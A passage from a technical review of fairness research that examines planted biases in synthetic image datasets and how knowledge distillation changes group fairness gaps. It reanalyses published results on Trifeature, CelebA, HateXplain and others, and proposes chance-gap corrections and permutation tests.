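| Distorted only | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Balanced training didn't give the smallest gap, just as it didn't for Bell and Sagun on FairFace. The gap was smallest under the strong bias, where all the training scans were distorted, but mainly because the other group's score fell. Compared with balanced training, the distorted group's score rose from 0.88 to 0.89, while the other group's fell from 0.93 to 0.88. The test set also had only 15 scans per group.

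Danaee and colleagues also tested a method for choosing which scans experts should label next. It favours uncertain cases from the group with worse results. Compared with a standard method based on uncertainty alone, it reduced the final gap by about 75% under the strong bias and 86% under the weak one. A benefit at both strengths is more convincing than a benefit at one, but two strengths show little about how the benefit varies with the strength of the bias.

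SimBA's warps don't change the volume of a brain region by a set amount. Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, added this control. If $A$ is a variable such as age, researchers can set

$$\text{target volume} = (\alpha A + \varepsilon) \times \text{original volume}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ determines how strongly $A$ affects the region. The volumes in the finished scans were off by between 0.3% and 2.66%. Libert-Scott and colleagues used the scans to test methods that infer causes from data. Earlier, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, had used synthetic images to evaluate image generators. Neither project was about fairness, but $\alpha$ would work well as an adjustable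 planted bias.

Face generators offer similar control over pictures of people. A researcher can ask for the same face at several ages and decide how often each age appears with a smile. But because the generator learned from photographs, making a face older may also add glasses or change the hair. Libert-Scott and colleagues raise the same problem with generated scans, since the quantities a generator learns may not correspond to single, independent attributes. People would have to check the faces for unintended changes before saying exactly what bias the images contain.

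### Biases that are too simple and methods made to fit them

The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) objects that SimBA can produce only local warps and artefacts of image intensity, while real scans contain many biases that interact. Stanley and colleagues themselves say that their results probably won't carry over directly to models trained on real data. For example, reweighing succeeded in their tests, but it corrects a correlation between a known group and the label, and that was the only bias they had planted.

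*FairSelect* gives each simulated clinical dataset a bias that a particular mitigation technique is supposed to correct. For instance, one dataset has wrong labels among borderline patients, and another has features that predict the outcome differently in each group. On these datasets, single techniques reduced the EOD by 1.8 points on average, and combinations reduced it by 3.3.

The same toolkit did much worse on real records of 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, where the task was to predict a stroke within two years. Single techniques reduced the EOD in only 22.3% of runs and raised it by 7.2 points on average. Combinations of techniques reduced it in 26.2% of runs and raised it by 16.3 points on average.

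The complexity of the bias is only one possible reason. The test patients also lived in different states from the training patients and had about twice the stroke rate (14.8% against 7.1%). Only about 350 of the test patients had a stroke, and the comparison split them by both race and gender, so the measured gaps are noisy. But noise alone should lower a gap roughly as often as it raises it, so the techniques probably did real harm in many of these runs.

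Milder signs of the same problem appear elsewhere. FFVAE did best on DSpritesUnfair, which its inventors created to test it, but two rival methods often did slightly better on CI-MNIST, which other researchers built. Balanced sampling reduced the largest gap on CIFAR-10S from 31.3 points to 7.1. On natural data, Jung and colleagues found that it reduced the gap from 21.8 to 5.2 on CelebA but only from 39.3 to 38.5 on UTKFace, a set of face photographs.

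*Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment with two radiology models trained on deliberately biased data. The patient attributes that best predicted a model's errors were nearly the same on real and generated scans, with correlations of 0.993 and 0.919. Generated images can therefore reveal the same failures as real ones. But because the bias was planted, the experiment doesn't show that planted biases resemble natural ones.

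Researchers can reduce the risk of tuning a mitigation method to the planted bias by developing it on one kind of bias and testing it on another. The risk is much smaller for ordinary distillation, because nobody designed it to remove a bias. The objection that planted biases are too simple still applies.

### A distillation test on correlated Trifeature

The existing designs suggest a way to test distillation, with shape as the target attribute and colour standing in for the sensitive one. As in Hermann and Lampinen's correlated sets, $p$ is the share of each shape's images that have its partner colour. Setting $p$ to 0.1 (balanced), 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 would give a usable curve.

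The task must be hard enough that the student makes some mistakes in recognising shapes. Otherwise colour has nothing to add, as in most of Hermann and Lampinen's runs, and the curves may all stay near zero. Researchers could blur the images equally in all colours until a non-distilled student gets about 80% of balanced test images right, which is close to the accuracy of Jung and colleagues' teacher.

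They should also set $p$ separately for the teacher, $p_T$, and the student, $p_S$.

| Teacher's images | Student's images | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | Does distillation change the gap without any planted bias? |
| Correlated | Balanced | Does the student pick up the teacher's bias? |
| Balanced | Correlated | Does a fair teacher protect the student? |
| Correlated | Correlated | What happens when both learn from the same biased data? |

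The second row is the most informative. A teacher that associates red with triangles may give a red square a 20% probability of being a triangle. Red squares are as common as red triangles in the student's own images, so if the student makes the same association, it could only have learned it from the teacher, not from the labels.

Let $G(p_T, p_S)$ be the gap of a distilled student and $B(p_S)$ that of a non-distilled student trained on the same images. Then

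$$\text{effect of distillation} = G(p_T, p_S) - B(p_S)$$

$$\text{part due to the teacher's bias} = G(p_T, p_S) - G(0.1, p_S)$$

Suppose a student trained without distillation has a gap of 1 point on balanced images, one distilled from a balanced teacher has a gap of 1.5 points, and one distilled from a strongly biased teacher has a gap of 6 points. Distillation from the biased teacher then adds 5 points to the gap, of which 4.5 come from the teacher's bias.

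To measure the gap, researchers should compare the accuracy on each shape in its partner colour with the accuracy on the same shape in the other nine colours, then average over the ten shapes. Comparing overall accuracy between colours would miss the bias, because every colour is the partner of exactly one shape and the advantages cancel out. Researchers can draw each test image in all ten colours at the same angle and position. With 1,000 drawings of each shape, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.4 percentage points or less.

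Some colours may be easier than others, so each of five repeats should use a new random list of partners, the same one for teacher and student. The whole test would need 20 teachers, 20 non-distilled students and 80 distilled ones.

None of the Trifeature studies described so far ran this test. The closest published experiment seems to be Jung and colleagues' on CIFAR-10S. They trained teachers on datasets with different amounts of skew and kept the skew in the student's images at 80%. The student's gap stayed almost the same however unfair the teacher was. But they tried this only with their fair distillation method, designed to filter out the teacher's bias, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias a student picks up through ordinary distillation.

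## Does distillation change fairness on Trifeature, and what do the measured gaps mean?

In the one detailed fairness study on Trifeature (released October 2024, journal version March 2025), Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that distilled students had smaller gaps between colours than a non-distilled student, and that the gaps shrank further as the temperature rose to 10. They found the same trend on photographs of faces and on social media posts. But the gaps on Trifeature are so small that chance differences between test images could produce gaps at least as large.

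### The Trifeature experiment

The teacher was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network. The student was LeNet-5, a much smaller network from 1998 that the researchers adapted for colour images. Both networks classified shapes, and colour stood in for the sensitive attribute. The researchers trained one version of LeNet-5 on the labels alone and the others by distillation, one at each whole-number temperature from 1 to 10 and at 20, 30 and 40. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

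DPD and EOD require a yes-or-no prediction, but Trifeature has ten shapes. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou therefore took one shape at a time and treated the other nine as a single "other" class. For triangles, the true positive rate for red is the share of red triangles that the network classifies as triangles, and the false positive rate is the share of other red shapes that it classifies as triangles. They calculated DPD and EOD across the ten colours for each shape, then averaged the results over the ten shapes.

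That average can be small even when one shape has a large gap. If a model recognises circles of one colour 10 points less often than circles of another, and the other nine shapes have no gap, the reported EOD is 1 point.

The table gives the averages over five runs, with accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | EOD | DPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100.00 | 0.00 | 3.64 |
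| Non-distilled student | 90.33 | 2.81 | 4.12 |
| Distilled, temperature 1 | 92.70 | 1.67 | 3.75 |
| Distilled, temperature 5 | 93.13 | 1.25 | 3.41 |
| Distilled, temperature 10 | 92.77 | 1.01 | 3.10 |
| Distilled, temperature 20 | 92.43 | 1.06 | 3.25 |
| Distilled, temperature 30 | 91.58 | 1.27 | 3.59 |
| Distilled, temperature 40 | 91.04 | 1.85 | 3.86 |

As the temperature rose from 1 to 10, the EOD fell at every step but one. Above 10, both gaps grew again. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute this to the teacher's probabilities, which become almost uniform at high temperatures and leave the student little to learn from. Even at a temperature of 40, the distilled student was slightly more accurate than the non-distilled one and had smaller gaps.

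The loss printed in the paper doesn't include the $T^2$ correction, but the researchers probably used it. Otherwise the student at temperature 10 would have learned almost entirely from the labels and should have resembled the non-distilled student. But it was 2.4 points more accurate, and its EOD was about a third as large.

The results for texture are harder to interpret because it isn't clear what the networks were predicting. The teacher's accuracy is 94.43%, compared with 100% in the colour results, and the non-distilled student's is 86.31%, compared with 90.33%. If the networks were classifying shape in both cases, their accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the researchers then grouped the images by colour or by texture. According to one caption, the networks classified shape, and colour and texture defined the groups. Another caption labels the two sets of results "shape" and "texture",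 which suggests that texture was the target in the second set. That would explain the different accuracies but leave unclear which attribute defined the groups. The EOD falls from 2.98 without distillation to 1.77 at temperature 10, the same trend as for colour, but the uncertainty about the task makes this weaker evidence.

### Results on faces and posts

On CelebA, the researchers distilled ResNet-50 into ResNet-18 and compared young and older faces on two tasks, recognising smiles and recognising eyeglasses. They also used HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, and merged its "hate" and "offensive" labels into a single toxic class. For this dataset, the teacher was BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, and the student was DistilBERT, a smaller version from 2019. The HateXplain groups contain posts rather than people, so for race, one group contains posts that refer to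 a racial group and the other contains the rest.

| Task and groups | Metric | Teacher | Non-distilled | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA smiling, age | EOD | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 4.98 |
| | DPD | 9.41 | 10.60 | 9.97 | 8.86 |
| CelebA eyeglasses, age | EOD | 1.18 | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| | DPD | 2.14 | 3.21 | 2.73 | 2.05 |
| HateXplain, gender | EOD | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.13 |
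| | DPD | 1.10 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 0.64 |
| HateXplain, race | EOD | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.64 |
| | DPD | 1.64 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 1.04 |

In every row, the student at temperature 10 had a smaller gap than the non-distilled student. Distillation cut the EOD for gender on HateXplain by about three-quarters, but cut the EOD on the CelebA tasks by only a fifth. At temperature 40, the CelebA smiling student's EOD was 6.05, almost back to the level of the non-distilled student.

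Individual fairness followed the same pattern. This score measures how much predictions differ between similar inputs, and lower is better.

| Model | CelebA | Trifeature | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Non-distilled student | 0.124 | 0.046 | 0.108 |
| Distilled, temperature 1 | 0.113 | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| Distilled, temperature 10 | 0.070 | 0.034 | 0.065 |

If the researchers calculated the score from probabilities, some of this improvement may only mean that the student became less confident. Suppose a student gives two similar faces probabilities of smiling of 0.9 and 0.1. If distillation moves these to 0.8 and 0.2, the difference falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but the student still classifies only the first face as smiling.

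Mohammadshahi and Ioannou note that gaps were smaller on Trifeature than on CelebA and attribute this to Trifeature's balanced attributes, but their eyeglasses results cast doubt on that explanation. The non-distilled student's EOD on the eyeglasses task was 1.76, lower than the 2.81 on Trifeature, even though CelebA's age groups are very unequal in size. Eyeglasses were also much easier to recognise than smiles, with an accuracy of about 98%, and a network that makes few errors has little room for a large gap. The Trifeature figures are also averaged over ten shapes, which makes them hard to compare with those for a single yes-or-no task.

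### Changes in class accuracy

The same study measured class bias on standard photo datasets with classes of equal size by counting the classes whose accuracy, relative to overall accuracy, differed significantly between two models. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the researchers distilled ResNet-50 into ResNet-18.

| Temperature | Classes that differ from the non-distilled student | Classes that differ from the teacher |
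|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 408 | 86 |

Chance alone would give about 50 classes in each cell, so the effect at temperature 2 is modest and the effect at 10 is large. As the temperature rose, the distilled student's strengths and weaknesses became less like the non-distilled student's and more like the teacher's. A second pair of networks, both vision transformers, gave similar counts.

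The evidence from smaller datasets is weaker. On CIFAR-100, the number of classes that differed from the non-distilled student rose from 5 at temperature 2, the number expected by chance, to 22 at temperature 10. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the researchers found at most one affected class at any temperature and took this as a sign that distillation affects classes unevenly. But they ran 180 tests across the two datasets (ten classes at nine temperatures on each), and nine were significant, about as many as chance would produce at a threshold of 0.05.

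The ImageNet result may explain the fairness results. If a higher temperature makes a student's errors more like its teacher's, the student will become fairer whenever the teacher is fairer than the non-distilled student. That was true in every comparison in the tables above. Distillation from a teacher with larger gaps than the non-distilled student might make the student less fair.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou suggest instead that the teacher's knowledge helps the student pay more attention to demographic attributes, which leads to more equal treatment, but they didn't test this. Measuring how accurately colour can be decoded from the student would show whether distillation changes how well the network represents it. But a network that represents colour better isn't necessarily fairer, because it could use colour as a misleading clue.

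### How much of the change comes from accuracy

A more accurate student tends to have a smaller EOD because it makes fewer errors. On Trifeature, the EOD fell by 40% between temperatures 1 and 10 while accuracy rose only from 92.70% to 92.77%, so accuracy can't explain the drop.

Higher accuracy may explain part of the first drop in EOD. Distillation at temperature 1 raised accuracy from 90.33% to 92.70%, which means about a quarter fewer errors. If the EOD had shrunk in proportion to the errors, it would have gone from 2.81 to about 2.12. It fell to 1.67, so on that assumption fewer errors would account for roughly 60% of the drop.

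Distillation at temperature 1 lowered the EOD on Trifeature by 1.14 points, a bigger change than any later step in temperature produced. This is puzzling because a teacher that classifies every test image correctly is probably very confident too, and at temperature 1 its probabilities would then be almost the same as the labels. The student should therefore have learned about the same thing as the non-distilled one. That is roughly what happened with smiles on CelebA, where distillation at temperature 1 changed the EOD only from 6.11 to 6.02.

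This could have ordinary explanations. A network can classify every image correctly with less than full confidence, for example by giving the correct shape a probability of 0.7 and spreading the rest over similar shapes. The two students might also have trained with different settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. The teacher's average confidence on the training images would help tell these explanations apart.

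### Why a perfect teacher had a DPD of 3.64

Because the teacher made no errors, its DPD reflects only the mix of test images. For triangles, the DPD is the largest difference between colours in the share of test images that show a triangle. In the full set of 100,000 images, triangles make up 10% of every colour, so the DPD is zero. In the test set, the DPD averaged 3.64 over the ten shapes, so a typical shape was a few percentage points more common in some colours than in others, for example 11.8% of red images and 8.2% of blue ones. The teacher's DPD also had a standard deviation of 0.00 across the five runs, as expected if it depends only on a fixed set of test images.

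The Trifeature results don't show that distilled students can be fairer than their teacher. No student matched the teacher's EOD of zero. Students did better only on DPD, starting at temperature 2, where they scored 3.56 against the teacher's 3.64. But the teacher's DPD comes entirely from the test images, not from unfair treatment of colours, so a lower DPD doesn't make a student fairer.

A student can even beat a perfect teacher on DPD by making mistakes. Suppose 12% of red test images and 8% of blue ones are triangles, so a perfect classifier has a gap of 4 points. A student recognises 92.8% of the triangles in each colour, and calls 0.8% of the other shapes triangles in each colour. Its rates of positive predictions are

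$$\text{red: } 0.12 \times 0.928 + 0.88 \times 0.008 = 0.118$$

$$\text{blue: } 0.08 \times 0.928 + 0.92 \times 0.008 = 0.082$$

The gap is now about 3.7 points. Like the teacher, the student treats the two colours exactly alike, and its DPD is lower only because it is less accurate. Errors at this rate alone would lower the teacher's DPD from 3.64 to about 3.35, and chance differences in the student's errors between colours would tend to raise it again. To reach 3.10, the student must also have tended to overpredict shapes in the colours where they were rare in the test set, or to miss them where they were common, which is not a desirable form of fairness.

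The same comparison on the other datasets gives a similar picture.

| Task and groups | Any student below the teacher's EOD? | Any student below the teacher's DPD? |
|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, colour | No | Yes, from temperature 2 |
| Trifeature, texture | No | Yes, from temperature 6 |
| CelebA smiling, age | No | Yes, from temperature 4 |
| CelebA eyeglasses, age | No | Yes, at temperature 10 |
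| HateXplain, gender | Yes, from temperature 8 | Yes, from temperature 7 |
| HateXplain, race | No | Yes, from temperature 7 |

The students had better DPD than the teacher in all six comparisons, but better EOD in only one. Their individual fairness scores were no better than the teacher's on any dataset.

Part of the DPD on CelebA also comes from the test images. With two groups, DPD can exceed EOD by at most the difference in the groups' base rates. For smiles, the teacher's DPD was 4.7 points larger than its EOD, so the share of smiling faces in the test set must have differed by at least 4.7 points between young and older people. A perfect classifier would have had a DPD at least that large. A student with a DPD below the teacher's 9.41 may therefore be treating people more evenly, or it may be reproducing a real difference less accurately.

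The one EOD improvement, for gender on HateXplain, is small, from 1.63 for the teacher to 1.13 for the best student. If a test set had 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic posts for each group, and a model had a 76% chance of classifying any post correctly, its EOD would still average about 2.2 points because of chance in which posts were sampled. A half-point difference between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is fairer.

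### The chance gap

That last calculation gives an example of a chance gap, the gap that a metric would show from sampling alone if the model treated all groups alike. The chance gap grows with the number of groups, because extreme values are more likely among many noisy measurements. If every group has the same true rate and the errors are roughly normal, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured rates is 1.13 standard errors for two groups and 3.08 for ten.

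Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the maximum minus the minimum, which DPD and EOD use. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. All six measures overestimated the true differences on average, even when the simulated model was equally accurate for everyone, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. Someone comparing ten language groups with two age groups could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across languages when there is no real difference.

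For one measure, the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues worked out the exact size of the overestimate. If $Y_k$ is the measured rate for group $k$, $\mu_k$ its true rate and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, then for $K$ groups

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

The second term is noise, so researchers can estimate and subtract it. Suppose the measured true positive rates of triangles in ten colours have a variance of 1.00 squared percentage points, and the average squared standard error is 0.65. The estimated true variance is then 0.35, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points instead of 1.0.

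Bootstrapping, the usual way to attach a margin of error, makes the problem worse. It draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure for each one. The test data already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds about the same amount again. Lum and colleagues tested this on 100 groups that all had a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. The bootstrap intervals should have contained zero 95% of the time, but they never did, even when the researchers subtracted the noise once. When they subtracted both the original noise and the noise added by resampling, the intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time.

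The correction can change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult census records and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups, some of which were tiny. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences for both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't prove the classifier was fair, since small groups may provide too little evidence to tell.

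### The chance gap on Trifeature

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou don't estimate a chance gap, but a rough calculation is possible. It assumes that a student's chance of recognising a given shape is the same in every colour and that the test images are independent random drawings. False positive rates hardly matter here, because each shape has nine times as many negative images as positive ones and the rates are low. The expected EOD for one shape is then

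$$3.08 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the student's accuracy on the shape and $n$ is the number of test images of that shape in each colour. The largest possible value of $n$ in the original set of 100,000 images from Hermann and Lampinen is 1,000. With $p = 0.93$, the standard error is 0.81 points and the chance gap is about 2.5 points.

The result depends on how the errors are spread over the shapes. If two shapes look alike and account for all the errors, the student's accuracy is 65% on those two and 100% on the other eight. The chance gap is then 4.6 points for each of the two and zero for the rest, so the average over all ten shapes is about 0.9 points. The table gives both versions for several test set sizes.

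| Test images | Images per shape and colour | Errors spread evenly | All errors in two shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the whole set) | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 10.1 | 3.8 |

The reported EODs are 2.81 for the non-distilled student and 1.01 to 1.67 for students distilled at temperatures from 1 to 10. A student that ignored colour could have gaps that large even on the largest possible test set. The figures therefore don't show that any of these students treated the colours differently, so they can't easily show that distillation made the treatment more equal.

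CelebA is different because it has only two age groups and a larger gap. If the researchers tested on a tenth of its 200,000 photographs, the standard error of the difference in true positive rates would be about 0.6 points at 93% accuracy. The 5 to 6 point gap for smiles is far larger, so the students almost certainly treated young and older faces differently.

### Two figures that don't fit together

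The paper doesn't give the size of its Trifeature test set. Readers can't infer the size from the dataset's name, because researchers who use Trifeature, such as Yarici and AlRegib, choose their own test sets.

The teacher's DPD of 3.64 points allows a rough estimate of the test set's size. If the researchers picked test images at random from the full set, the share of triangles in each colour would vary around 10% by chance. The teacher's DPD would be the gap between the largest and smallest of those ten shares, or about 3.08 standard errors. That implies a standard error of 1.18 points, which corresponds to roughly 600 test images of each colour, or 6,000 in all, though any total from about 4,500 to 8,500 would be plausible.

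Other ways of splitting the data fit less well. In Hermann and Lampinen's uncorrelated validation sets, each shape is equally common in every colour, so a perfect classifier would have a DPD of zero. On 200 combinations chosen at random, its DPD would be around 18 points.

The reported EODs are much too small for a test set of 6,000 images, with those for distilled students going as low as 1.01. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points if the errors were spread evenly across shapes, nearly 4 if two shapes accounted for them all, and about 1.8 if one shape did. Real differences between colours would, on average, only widen the gap.

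So at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The test set may have been larger and unbalanced for some reason other than random sampling, or the researchers' code may have grouped the colours or averaged the results differently from the published method. The results also vary surprisingly little between runs. For colour, the standard deviation of a student's EOD over five runs was at most 0.09 points. Five networks with different random starting points would have to make almost the same mistakes on the same images to agree so closely.

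The EOD fell too steadily as the temperature rose for the trend to be an accident, and the students all faced the same task. Something about their errors probably changed, but not necessarily the way they treated colours. If a higher temperature concentrated the errors in fewer shapes, the EOD would fall even if colour never mattered. On the whole set of images, this could lower the EOD from 2.5 points to 0.9 with no change in accuracy, a larger fall than the reported one from 1.67 to 1.01. The ImageNet results make this explanation plausible, since a higher temperature shifted accuracy between classes there.

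### What would settle it

The most useful extra information would be a table for each colour showing how many test images of each shape the student classified as each of the ten shapes. With these tables, which would hold only 1,000 numbers per student, anyone could recalculate the metrics, check whether the errors are concentrated in a few shapes, and subtract the noise as Lum and colleagues do. The researchers' code would also show exactly how they chose the test images and defined the groups.

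Shuffling the groups is a direct test for small gaps. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) describes a general procedure, which could be applied to Trifeature.

1. Calculate the EOD for colour on the real test set.
2. Keep each image's true shape and the student's prediction, but shuffle the colour labels among images of the same shape.
3. Recalculate the EOD, and repeat the shuffling 1,000 times.
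4. Count how often the shuffled EOD is at least as large as the real one.

After shuffling, colour has no connection with the student's errors, so the average shuffled EOD is the chance gap. That average accounts for the number of images and how errors are spread over shapes. If the real EOD is 1.01 and half of the shuffled ones are larger, the test gives no evidence that the student treats colours differently. If only 3 of the 1,000 are larger, the student probably does. The 2020 paper also divides some measures by their estimated standard deviation before comparing them, and uses simulations to argue that the test needs this step.

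To study distillation itself, researchers could subtract the chance gap from each student's EOD and compare the excess. Suppose the non-distilled student has an EOD of 2.81 and a chance gap of 2.6, and the student distilled at temperature 10 has an EOD of 1.01 and a chance gap of 0.9. The excess would fall only from about 0.2 to 0.1 points, so almost all of the apparent improvement would come from a change in which shapes the student gets wrong. The subtraction isn't exact, because EOD is a maximum minus a minimum and real differences and noise don't simply add in it, but it would reveal a problem of this size.

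Generating more test images would be simpler still. With 100,000 images of each shape in each colour, a model with 93% accuracy and evenly spread errors would still have a gap of about 0.25 points by chance. Using equal numbers of every combination would also bring a perfect teacher's DPD to zero.

### A flawless teacher

Better measurements would still not show whether a student inherits its teacher's bias, which is one of the main worries about distillation. The Trifeature teacher recognised every shape in every colour, so it had no uneven errors to pass on. If its students become fairer as they imitate it more closely, this shows only that imitating a teacher that is equally accurate on every colour can improve fairness.

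The teacher could still have a less obvious bias. It might give the correct shape a probability of 0.99 for red images and 0.80 for blue ones while still classifying every image correctly. The student would then learn from different probabilities for the two colours, even though the teacher's EOD is zero. A table of the teacher's average confidence for each colour would show this.

The other teachers in the study made uneven errors, but their gaps were all smaller than those of the non-distilled students. To find out whether distillation passes on bias, researchers need a teacher whose gap is larger than the non-distilled student's, such as one trained on Trifeature images with a planted correlation between shape and colour.

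## Does the distillation result hold on other data and models?

Some studies of other datasets have found distilled students to be fairer than the models they were compared with, and others have found them to be less fair. Many of these findings don't conflict, because the researchers compared different pairs of models. Suppose a teacher has an EOD of 4 points, a small model trained on the labels alone has 8, and the same small model trained by distillation has 6. Distillation has narrowed the small model's gap by 2 points, but replacing the teacher with the distilled student would widen the gap by 2 points.

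| Comparison | What differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student with teacher | Training, and usually size | What changes when a small model replaces a large one? |
| Distilled with non-distilled student | Training only | What does distillation do? |
| High with low temperature | Temperature only | Does the temperature matter? |

On Trifeature, the distilled students had a smaller EOD than the non-distilled student, and the EOD was smaller at temperature 10 than at 1.

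### Students and their teachers

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* covers four datasets in which a misleading clue usually agrees with the label. Two contain images. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the clue is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds and the clue is the background. The other two contain pairs of sentences, and the clue is shared words, which are an unreliable sign that the sentences are related. The researchers trained four types of network in five sizes, with ordinary training and with eight methods for reducing bias, and repeated each experiment three times.

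The spurious gap is performance on ordinary test data minus performance on data where the clue fails. For images, the second figure is accuracy on the worst-performing group. Students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary data and 7.3 points below them on the harder data, so the students relied more on the misleading clues than the teachers did.

The size of the effect is less certain. Those two figures imply that the spurious gap grew by 2.2 points, but the reported average difference is 12.7. Averaging absolute differences could explain a figure of up to 12.4, which is still below the reported 12.7.

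Speech recognition gives a different result. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compares versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with their distilled students. Across 27 combinations of teacher, student, numerical precision and test set, the gap between demographic groups narrowed in 21, widened in 4 and barely changed in 2. Pruning, which removes weights, and quantization below 8 bits, which stores weights less precisely, widened the gap and did most harm to groups for which the model already performed badly.

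However, the distilled students made more mistakes overall in all 27 combinations, and error rates rose for every group. The gap narrowed only in relative terms, and many speakers would reasonably object to calling that an improvement. For example, if one group's word error rate rises from 5% to 7% and another's from 10% to 13%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.86 but the difference grows from 5 to 6 points.

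The mixed results on the Adult census records are weaker evidence. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, the student's DPD was slightly smaller than the teacher's for sex (0.176 against 0.180) and larger for race (0.256 against 0.240). The test set had 2,000 people, and the researchers included every racial group with at least 20 of them. If a group of 20 has five high earners, changing the prediction for one of those five moves the group's true positive rate by 20 points, more than three times the rise in the racial EOD.

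Results are less encouraging for graph neural networks, which classify people or objects partly by the links between them, such as friendships. Developers often distil these networks into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network that runs faster because it doesn't need the links. Capetz, Sun and Subramonian (2025), in *Fairness Implications of GNN-to-MLP Knowledge Distillation*, found that this generally made fairness worse on both synthetic and real data. *RELIANT* (2023) had warned that students of graph networks tend to inherit their teachers' bias and even exaggerate it. An MLP student also loses the links its teacher used, so the harm may not come from distillation alone.

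### Distilled and non-distilled students

*How Knowledge Distillation Mitigates the Synthetic Gap in Fair Face Recognition* (Neto, Colakovic et al., 2024) is the closest match to the Trifeature experiment that uses photographs of people. Its teacher, ResNet-100, was trained on photographs of 7,000 people from each of four ethnic groups. The students were ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for phones. The models had to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and were tested on 6,000 pairs for each group.

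Neto and colleagues trained student models with and without distillation on real faces, on computer-generated faces and on a mixture. They measured the gap between groups by the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies and by the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. The table shows some of the results for one of their two loss functions.

| Student | Training faces | Distilled? | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Error ratio |
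|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Real | No | 95.18% | 1.16 | 1.83 |
| ResNet-34 | Real | Yes | 95.75% | 0.87 | 1.63 |
| MobileFaceNet | Real | No | 91.13% | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| MobileFaceNet | Real | Yes | 92.08% | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-34 | Generated | No | 84.62% | 3.61 | 1.75 |
| ResNet-34 | Generated | Yes | 92.39% | 2.21 | 2.11 |

The standard deviation fell in all 13 comparisons between a distilled and a non-distilled student, but the error ratio rose in 7 of them. For ResNet-34 trained on generated faces, distillation cut the error rate on African faces from 19.5% to 10.0% and on Caucasian faces from 11.1% to 4.7%. The error rate on African faces fell by more percentage points but by a smaller proportion.

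As on Trifeature, every distilled student's standard deviation fell between those of the non-distilled student and the teacher, wherever all three figures are available. But Neto and colleagues used a different kind of distillation. They trained the student to match the teacher's 512-number representation of each face, so there was no temperature to raise.

Chai, Jang and Wang (2022), in *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation*, used output probabilities to distill ResNet-152 into ResNet-18 on three datasets: COMPAS, used to predict whether defendants will reoffend; an updated version of Adult; and CelebA. They ran each experiment five times, with new data splits each time. The table gives EOD in percentage points.

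| Task and groups | Teacher | Non-distilled student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39.64 | 38.34 | 21.32 |
| COMPAS, sex | 34.41 | 20.25 | 14.32 |
| New Adult, race | 17.76 | 14.43 | 10.34 |
| New Adult, gender | 24.47 | 18.82 | 12.23 |
| CelebA attractiveness, gender | 31.47 | 26.42 | 11.43 |
| CelebA gender, age | 17.46 | 17.32 | 10.13 |

Distillation reduced the EOD in every row while lowering accuracy by about 1 point, so better accuracy can't explain the improvement. Giving the teacher's probabilities more weight in the loss also tended to reduce the EOD, though not steadily on COMPAS or New Adult.

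The teacher's figures may be less reliable. The teacher reached 84% accuracy on COMPAS, while none of the students exceeded 65%. Such a large gap suggests that the teacher may have been scored partly on examples it was trained on. This wouldn't affect the comparison between the two students.

### When distillation makes a student less fair

Most of the spurious-gap experiments had the opposite result. On average, distillation raised performance by 1.4 points on ordinary data and lowered it by 0.7 points on data where the misleading clue failed, so the gap between them grew by about 2 points.

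On the sentence datasets, a distilled student usually scored within 1 point of the non-distilled student when the clue failed. The gap between its scores on ordinary data and on these cases grew mainly because it did better on ordinary data. On the image datasets, distillation also lowered worst-group accuracy. The table shows by how many points, averaged over the image datasets and training methods.

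| Size of teacher | Smallest student | Student the same size as the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Small | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 3.3 | 0.3 |
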